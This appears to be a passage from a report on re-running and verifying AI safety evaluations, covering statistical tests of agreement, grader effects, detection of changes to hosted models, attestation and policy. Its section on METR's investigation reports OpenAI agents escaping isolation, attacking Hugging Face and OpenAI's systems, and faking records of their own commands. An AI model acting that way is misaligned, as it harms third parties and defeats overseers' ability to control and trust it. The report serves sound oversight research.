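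The closest thing to an independent re-run comes from two institutes in Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how they tested three models on the same 12 office tasks. In one task, the agent has to send business partners a meeting summary without revealing that its own company may sue them. Each institute wrote six of the tasks and ran all 12 ten times with every model. They agreed on the scoring criteria and used the same model as judge, but each built its own harness and environment.

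The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for doing the work correctly and handling data safely.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Written by Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Written by Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Written by South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Written by South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
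| Written by South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the combined scores differ by 23 points. This gap had almost nothing to do with safety. Model B handled data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's, but it did the work correctly in 35 of Singapore's runs and only 21 of South Korea's.

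Similar totals can also hide differences. On South Korea's tasks, Singapore's and South Korea's results for Model C are less than a point apart in the table, yet the model did all the work correctly in 65% of Singapore's runs and 50% of South Korea's. In South Korea's runs, 19% of the safety criteria never applied because the agent hadn't reached the relevant step, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's.

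Part of the remaining difference comes from how the institutes counted runs. Singapore's percentages for the Korean tasks leave out 17 runs that hit the step limit. If those runs count as failures, Singapore's results become 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within two percentage points of South Korea's.

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built harnesses, even when both teams try to match them. They don't identify the cause of the gap for Model B, but the two set-ups differed in several ways. A second model played the user in both. It took turns with the agent in Singapore's harness, but in South Korea's the agent had to call a tool to communicate with it, so an agent that didn't call the tool could have missed information it needed. Some of South Korea's tools also connected to live services that Singapore had replaced with imitations. Running one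 institute's harness on the other's machines, then changing one of these features at a time, could show which of them affected the results.

The joint test is good evidence of how much a different harness can change a score. But the report identifies the models only by letter, so outsiders can't repeat the test or use it to check the safety of a particular model.

### What a re-run takes

The teams above needed more than a link to the code:

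- Files. They needed the code, the data, the version numbers of the libraries and, for agent tasks, the container images or a working recipe for them. The files also have to stay online. Two of the repositories in Chen's survey expired between the first check and the download, because their authors had put them on a site that hosts files temporarily for anonymous review.
- Access. Tests of hosted models need an account with the provider, and some data need the owner's permission. Salunkhe and colleagues counted anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request as unavailable.
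- Hardware. Zhao and Lin's package needs Docker, a network connection to install it and about 10 GB of disk space. Chu and colleagues used a server with four A100s, and the largest tasks in RECLAIM allowed 96 hours on an H100. The type of processor matters too: some agents in RECLAIM failed because the authors' software had no ready-made version for the cluster's Arm processors.
- Money. An attempt in RECLAIM cost $12.21 on average, mostly for GPU time. Because most attempts failed, each confirmed success cost $66. Hosted models can cost far more, as with the $9,600 run of Terminal-Bench 4.0.
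- Hours. The safety benchmarks that ran took Chu and colleagues about two hours each, including debugging. The repairs themselves can be quick. In Chen's sample, installing missing software took between 7 seconds and about two minutes.
- Help from the authors. The test of DeputyBench would have ended at the first step if nobody had supplied the missing piece. The institutes in Singapore and South Korea designed their tasks together and agreed on the criteria before they started. A stranger who can't reach the authors has to find all of this in the published files.

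## How to decide whether two runs agree

A re-run almost never gives exactly the published number, even when nobody has made a mistake. Before the re-run, somebody should decide how large a difference is acceptable. Otherwise, a team can call a four-point gap small if it wants to confirm the score, or large if it doubts the score.

Whether two runs agree depends on how much the score varies by chance, which the teams can calculate, and on how large a difference would matter to the people who use the score, which is a judgement. For example, a hospital that would accept a model with a 2% unsafe rate but not one with a 5% rate needs a tolerance well below three percentage points.

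### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the average of many repetitions. For a test with *n* tasks, of which the model passes a share *p*, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. Two independent runs both vary, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or 2.5 points. About 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, a margin of 5 points, so a re-run that scores anywhere from 75% to 85% is compatible with the original. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

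This formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. That is appropriate for predicting how a model would do on other, similar tasks, but a re-run uses the same tasks. A model that always passes the same 400 tasks and always fails the other 100 will score exactly 80% every time, yet the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". Two runs of an unchanged benchmark differ only by prediction noise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction, and its *New Report* explains that the simple formula gives too wide an interval for a score on a fixed set of questions.

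### What per-task results add

With the result of every task, the two teams can measure how often their runs disagree. In this invented example, the original run passes 400 of 500 tasks and the re-run passes 384, a gap of 3.2 points:

| | Passed in the re-run | Failed in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the original | 377 | 23 |
| Failed in the original | 7 | 93 |

The gap is within the five-point margin, so it looks like chance. But the runs disagree on only 30 tasks, or 6%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if the true pass rate has not changed, the variance of the difference is the disagreement rate divided by the number of tasks. The paired margin is therefore

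1.96 × √(0.06/500) = 0.021

or 2.1 points, and the gap of 3.2 points is well outside it.

McNemar's test (1947) leads to the same conclusion by counting how many disagreements go each way. If nothing had changed, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 7 would happen about once in 200 times.

The five-point margin is much wider because the simple formula treats the two runs as unrelated, as if passing a task once made the model no more likely to pass it again. The runs would then disagree on 32% of tasks. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2 when someone compares a model with an optimized copy of itself. If a benchmark publishes only its total score, outsiders can calculate only the wide margin.

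Per-task results can also reveal changes when total scores are identical. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. The two had exactly the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they had answered different questions correctly.

### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

A comparison with too few tasks can miss a real difference. With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error for an unpaired comparison is 16 points, so a re-run that scored 70% would not be significantly different.

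Safety tests are often this small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used 35 harmful requests as one of three tests of whether further training had changed a model. That test could reliably detect a change only if it was at least 11 to 23 points. The joint test by Singapore's and South Korea's institutes has the same weakness. Five of its six pairs of scores were within five points of each other, but the simple formula gives margins of 13 to 17 points for the six. The five close pairs are therefore only weak evidence of agreement, though the 23-point gap for Model B is hard to explain by chance.

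An equivalence test assumes that the runs differ by more than a stated margin unless the data rule this out. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, accepts two versions of a model as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

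The table applies this rule to three invented re-runs. Each differs from its original on 6% of tasks, and the teams have agreed on a margin of 3 points in either direction.

| Tasks | Original minus re-run | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4 points | −1.4 to 2.2 | The runs agree |
| 500 | 3.2 points | 1.4 to 5.0 | The runs differ, possibly by more than the margin |
| 100 | 2.0 points | −2.0 to 6.0 | Undecided: too few tasks |

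Two runs can also differ measurably and still be equivalent, if the difference is within a set margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used an equivalence margin of 10 points between the two languages. A paired test detected a difference for four models, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points. Ten points may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would be too wide for an unsafe rate of 5%, because a re-run at 12% could count as agreement.

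Teams can work out in advance how many tasks they need. Singh's formula, for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is truly no difference, comes to

*n* = 6.18 × *d*/*m*²

where *d* is the disagreement rate and *m* the margin. With 6% disagreement, a margin of 3 points takes 412 tasks and a margin of 2 points takes 927. Few people seem to do this calculation. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin beforehand.

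### How much agents vary between runs

Repeated runs of the same agent disagree far more often than 6% of the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement. It tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two temperatures per model, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

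The best and worst of the ten runs of each configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, the difference between two single runs of the same agent has a 95% margin of 4.2 points, and the two runs disagree on about 22% of the tasks. To show equivalence within 3 points, each team would need about 1,550 attempts, or just over three at each of the 500 tasks. Anthropic's advice to distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points seems, if anything, lenient for scores from single runs.

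Setting the temperature to 0 did not help. The standard deviations were then 1.0 to 1.8 points, and for one model and harness the figure rose from 0.7 to 1.2. The runs did stay identical for longer. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very early in an agent's work.

In a task about Django, a toolkit for building websites, a small difference in planning decided which of two runs at temperature 0 passed. Their outputs matched for the first 93 tokens. Then one run planned to search for a particular piece of code, while the other planned to look through Django's source more widely. The narrower search led to a fix in the wrong place, and that run failed.

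### Temperature, seeds and repeated attempts

A seed is the starting number for a random-number generator. Two runs with the same seed make the same random draws, so they should produce the same text at any temperature if the model's probabilities are also identical. A different batch size or graphics processor can change those probabilities. A fixed seed is therefore useful for finding faults on one machine, but runs that agree there may differ on another.

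Lowering the temperature also changes what the benchmark measures. In Bjarnason and colleagues' smaller harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A better approach is to keep the temperature people use in practice and average several attempts at each task.

Four attempts per task halve the prediction noise in a score, and nine cut it to a third. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a two-point difference between them, and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Extra attempts help less in estimating how a model would handle new tasks. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, extra attempts can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest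 comes from the choice of tasks.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how misleading a single answer can be as evidence of whether a model refuses a request. Four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

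Larsen then took the most common label among the 20 answers as the correct one and checked how often fewer answers from Llama 3.1 8B would have given the same result:

| Answers per request | Agreement with all 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

Using a single answer therefore misclassified about 7.5% of requests. These figures combine results from the four temperatures, but most benchmarks use only one. A single answer matched the majority of five for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, but for only 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The overall refusal rate may be more stable than the individual classifications, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

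The most common label can hide a risk. A model that refuses a request 16 times out of 20 is labelled as refusing, but a persistent user could get it to comply by asking again. Larsen estimates that a user would typically need two tries in cases where a model complied at least once. A benchmark should therefore publish how often the model complied with each request as well as the most common label.

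### Rare failures

The standard-error formula is unreliable when a model has no failures in a run, because it gives a standard error of 0, as if the result were certain.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 500 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. *R-BED* (2026) gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

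*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A run with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still get through the set without a failure 59% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes it from a model that fails half as often.

The bound assumes independent trials that resemble real use. Asking 50 questions ten times each gives 500 attempts but covers only 50 situations. The bound also needs an exact count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a reported "0%" without the number of trials or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures. Two failures in 500, for example, round to 0%.

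Two runs can easily get opposite results under a zero-failure rule. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills that allows no safety aborts in 100 episodes. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of passing. In one case, one version of a skill passed with no aborts and another failed with one, which is not evidence that the two versions differ.

If two runs have the same number of trials and one has no failures, the other needs at least six failures for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. A single failure still matters because it shows that the model can produce the unsafe behavior. The team that observed it should publish the transcript even if the two failure rates agree statistically.

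### Separating the grader from the model

Two teams can also get different scores because their graders differ, and this effect can be larger than any discussed so far in this section. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the score for the same outputs on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Regrading saved outputs separates this effect from changes in the model. Each team's grader scores both sets of outputs, as in this invented example of unsafe rates:

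| | Original team's grader | Second team's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 12% | 17% |
| New outputs | 13% | 18% |

The published rate was 12% and the re-run gave 18%. Changing the grader adds five points whichever outputs it is applied to, and changing the outputs adds one, so most of the gap comes from the grader. Without the original outputs, the second team might have concluded that the model had become less safe.

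A model used as a grader may also label the same reply differently when it scores it again. In the study of further training, Kaplan had the same grader score 600 saved replies twice, and 98.5% of the labels matched. The grader contributed only 2% to 16% of the variation in the comparisons, so adding questions would have improved precision more than finding a better grader. A grader's consistency can depend on which model wrote the replies. Larsen found requests to which a model had given exactly the same answer five times, and checked whether a grader had given all five the same label. The labels differed for 9 of 154 such requests with one model, but for only 1 of 643 with another.

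A grader's consistent errors mostly cancel when it scores both runs, but they still distort the measured failure rate, especially when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the safe ones. The reported unsafe rate will be 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flagged answers will be safe. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a test for whether a failure rate is below a safety limit that allows for such errors. If few answers are flagged, people can read them all, as in the review that kept only 17 of 63 apparent refusal changes.

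### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If the difference is larger than the agreed margin, the second team can look for the cause by changing one layer at a time, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Recalculate the original score from its published verdicts, with the same rule for void attempts as in the re-run.
2. Regrade the original outputs with the re-run's grader.
3. Compare the records of both runs: the rendered prompts, harness commit, temperature, token limits and reasoning setting. The reasoning setting alone can matter a great deal. One model that Kaplan had trained partly on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 2% of medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.
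4. Repeat the re-run with nothing changed, to measure how far its score moves by chance.
5. Run the original harness on the second team's machine, with everything else as in the re-run.
6. Switch to the original container image, then to the original memory and time limits, then to the original network rules.
7. For an open-weight model, check the hash of the weights, then match the number format, server software and type of graphics processor. Batch-invariant GPU kernels can show whether batching is responsible.

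The team should undo each change before making the next, so that every result shows the effect of one setting. If no single change closes the gap, two settings may be acting together. For example, a slow model server and a short time limit may do no harm alone but cause many failures together. The team can then keep each change as it adds the next, until the scores match. Reversing the last change should bring the gap back.

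The unchanged repeat in step 4 can also reveal faults in the analysis. In the study of optimized models, Kaplan compared two ordinary runs of the same model, then compared them with a faster method that should in theory give equally good answers. A difference between the ordinary runs would have suggested a fault in the grader or the analysis, while a difference only with the faster method would have suggested a fault in the software. This check exposed two software defects during development.

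To save money, a team investigating why two runs disagree can start by rerunning only the tasks whose results differed. The model passes many of these tasks only some of the time, so some results will change again whatever the team does. The team therefore needs to repeat the tasks several times with nothing changed, as a control, as well as with the new setting. Kadadekar used such a control when testing batch-invariant GPU kernels, rerunning the unstable items on the standard server too. The team still needs to confirm any cause it finds this way on the full benchmark.

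With a hosted model, the second team cannot carry out step 7. If the first six steps don't explain the gap, the provider may have changed the model or the way it runs, but the team can't confirm this from outside. It can ask the original team to repeat its run in the same week. If both teams get the new score, the model service has probably changed since the original run. If the original team still gets its old score, the cause is more likely a difference between the set-ups that the records missed.

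## What can be checked without a company's private records, and what cannot

An outsider who re-runs a benchmark on a hosted model can match the original harness, container image and time limits, but not the model itself. Outsiders cannot check claims about real use by re-running anything, because the evidence is other people's private sessions.

| Check | Open-weight model on one's own machine | Hosted model | Claim about real use |
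|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade the original outputs | Yes, if the authors publish them | Yes, if the authors publish them | Only by people to whom the company shows the sessions |
| Re-run the test | Yes, with the same weights | Yes, but on whatever the provider serves that day | No |
| Find the cause of a different result | Yes, by changing one part at a time | Only for the parts outside the provider's service | No |

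### Why a fixed harness does not fix a hosted model

A provider can change which model a name refers to, or keep the same weights and change the instructions and settings used with them. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, providers choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message), usually without documenting them. The chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an unintended system prompt three times in 2025.

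Filters can also differ between customers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records of a hacking incident. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with this work until the company let METR use the model without them. Two teams could therefore run the same hacking benchmark on "GPT-5.6 Sol" and get very different scores because their accounts have different filters.

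The provider's hardware and software can also fail unnoticed. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Scores from a benchmark run in those weeks would have reflected the faults as well as the model.

### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can't see these changes directly, but they can look for their effects. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Each one-token reply came with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate, so the team compared averages over 24 requests with averages over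 the next 24. It recorded a change only when the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual range.

The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If every endpoint changed at that average rate, about one in three would change within six months. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, so open weights guarantee a stable model only to people who run it themselves.

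Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they could not share details. Some may be harmless. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the service made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. The method avoids log probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through the reseller OpenRouter return them. It uses prompts for which two tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At temperature 0, small rounding differences make the server return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. After even a slight change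 to the model, the server usually returns only one of them.

The team monitored five such prompts per endpoint and sent each one three times a day. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all match by chance one time in four. The probability of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)^5, or about one in 1,000. Over 23 days, the team found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had started sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Anyone who re-ran a benchmark under the old name after the switch tested a model with about twice as many parameters.

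Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show whether it served the advertised model in the first place. *API-TAIL* tests this for models with public weights. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each of the endpoint's replies is under that copy. An unusual temperature or system prompt shifts all the replies together, so the method corrects for this by finding the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. Too high a count suggests that another model wrote some of the replies.

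In simulated audits of 200 requests, with 10% answered by a cheaper model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. However, it never detected the substitution when one version of Qwen3.6-27B replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, under ordinary user settings. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier study that found such checks unreliable against quantized copies and partial substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that an auditor's ability to detect lower precision depends on the model and the prompts. A clean result therefore doesn't prove that the provider is serving the original weights.

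Checks like these are cheap enough to run with every benchmark of a hosted model. The text-only method costs about $0.52 per endpoint per year at hourly intervals, and an *API-TAIL* audit costs less than $0.16 in requests. A team can run one before, during and after its benchmark and publish the results in the evidence bundle. The team should also repeat a few of the benchmark's own items, because a new filter that blocks only harmful requests would not change the reply to "x".

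### What usage records can show

A benchmark's unsafe rate depends on which tasks it includes. OpenAgentSafety deliberately puts agents in risky situations, so a 50% unsafe rate there does not measure how often an office worker's agent leaks a file. Only records of real use can show that. These records can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, and they cover far more cases. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million sessions takes about three million sessions without a failure, far more than a set of 500 tasks can provide.

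Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows what a company can publish from its private records. It covers work done with Claude Code rather than harm, but a safety study could use the same design. Anthropic had a model read and classify about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over that period. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise.

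Anthropic published these totals, its category definitions and some paraphrased examples with the study, but not the 400,000 sessions. Many of the examples come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. Outsiders can apply the definitions to SWE-chat and see whether the resulting labels make sense, but they can't recalculate the 33% or the 19%. Anthropic also compared its labels with its telemetry and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes, but outsiders can't repeat that comparison. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

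A grader's false alarms are a bigger problem here than on a benchmark, because they distort a rate most when failures are rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, the measured rate will be roughly ten times the true rate. A company can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates, but readers have to trust the company's measurement of those error rates.

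An outside evaluator could supply those error rates by labelling a random sample of sessions. The company could also publish the number of sessions, its reasons for excluding any and the classifier's full instructions. Another approach is to use the private records to find out which harms occur, then build fictional tasks that resemble them. Outsiders could run those tasks but would still have to trust the company about how common the harms are.

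### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Their August 2026 report is a detailed example of outsiders working with a company's private records.

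All of the main records came from OpenAI:

- about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files;
- about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

The team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. On the first visit it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. METR noted in its drafts that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

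OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

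To test how complete the transcripts it received were, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had sent them. It estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR had to take OpenAI's word on other points, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board.

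The transcripts were not fully reliable, because in about 7% of them agents had faked the record of some of their own commands, though METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. There was too much text for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it on purpose.

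One LessWrong reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that the report should not be called independent, since OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite METR again. Another objected to the narrow dates and questions. These are fair criticisms of the terms, but the report also contains findings that embarrass OpenAI, and the company widened access when METR pointed out gaps, so the report is much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes that account, a 37-page document published the same day as METR's report. METR did not see the document beforehand or check its claims. To regrade METR's findings, readers would need the transcripts, which remain with OpenAI.

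### Sealed tests

METR saw a company's records after an incident, whereas in a sealed test an outside body produces the evidence itself, using questions that developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes AITE, a programme of this kind that NIST has started. It will begin with models that process images as well as text. As with AILuminate's hidden prompts, the public has to trust the organiser, but the organiser has less reason than a developer to want a high score.

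A sealed test works best if the tester can run the model on its own machines. The provider of a hosted model sees every question, so the tester needs either new questions each time or a binding promise from the provider to delete them.

### Attestation

Attestation could show an outsider which program a distant server is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, explain how it works:

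1. The server loads a program into the protected area.
2. The processor's built-in software computes a hash of the program's initial code and data, called the measurement.
3. It signs the measurement with a key that belongs to that processor.
4. The outsider verifies the signature, for example through a service run by the chip's maker.
5. The outsider compares the measurement with a reference value for the program that should be running.

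The signature proves that a genuine processor loaded a program with that hash, but it doesn't show what the program does. To find out, somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and get exactly the same hash. A few experts can do this and publish the hash they get, so other users don't have to. But if nobody can rebuild the program, users have to trust the developer that the reference value matches the source code. A provider could then publish harmless source code, run something else and still pass every attestation check.

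Wilde and colleagues tested how often outsiders can do this last step. They examined 115 deployments of software for trusted execution environments, such as databases, payment networks and messaging services. Only 27 came with both source code and a reference to compare against. The team compiled 25 of these, but following the public instructions produced a match for only seven. Three more matched after the developers supplied missing details. The other 105 deployments, or 91%, were not reproducible.

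The obstacles resemble those that prevent people from rebuilding container images. A rebuild of Microsoft's CCF, a framework for secure applications, matched the original only after its developers revealed the name of the folder they had built it in. Two other programs create a new security certificate during every build, so their hashes always change. The blockchain platform Secret Network signs one version of its program with a secret key, so no outsider can reproduce it. Tools such as Nix seem to help. Three of the seven commercial projects that used them were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 whose build system the team couldn't identify. Most of these problems are solvable, but only one of the 12 developers the team interviewed said reproducibility was a priority.

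To fix a hosted model in this way, a provider would have to include the server software, system prompt and filters in the measured program, and have that program check the hash of the weights. The provider could keep the weights secret and publish only their hash. An outsider could then confirm that two runs months apart used the same model, without learning anything else about it. The protected area would also have to include the graphics processors that do most of the computation. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

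### Official requirements

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies only to the most advanced models and says that managing their risks will often require "at least the state of the art". Appendix 3.5 requires developers to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Developers are exempt if they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

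The first exemption depends partly on benchmark scores, because developers have to show that the two models perform comparably. A developer could therefore avoid an outside check by relying on a score that no outsider has verified. European officials have stronger rights than the public. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, access to models or a recall. These powers let officials check a company's claims, but they don't oblige the company to publish the evidence.

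In the United States, NIST has drafted voluntary guidance called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Researchers at Princeton University, in their comments, summarise the draft as covering how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. The draft does not give outsiders a right of access to a model or its records.

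There is less guidance for safety tests. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of national AI institutes, does not cover attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. It also refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents for problems specific to testing agents, such as how to set up the sandbox.

### The case for secrecy

Privacy is the best reason to withhold records of real use. People discuss their health, their employers and their customers with AI models, and removing names does not always hide who they are. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold records of tests with invented users. The transcripts METR studied recorded agents working on a benchmark, so OpenAI could probably publish many of them after removing passwords and details of other companies' systems.

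Security is a good reason to delay publishing the transcript of a successful attack, but much of the danger is gone once the affected company fixes the flaw. An exact description of a filter may help people bypass it for as long as the filter is in use.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed details of how it had trained and used its internal model, along with some figures on the scale of the runs. Competitors might well learn something from these, but they would learn very little from an announcement that a hosted model changed on a certain date. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects a model's output, whatever the cause. Issuing a new version number for every change to the weights, system prompt or filters would be enough to warn people not to compare old scores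 with new ones.

The most difficult objection is that companies may stop inviting outsiders if the resulting reports hurt them. METR acknowledges that this concern influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A LessWrong commenter would go further and legally require outside investigations above a set level of severity, with the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. Investigators would then no longer need companies to invite them.
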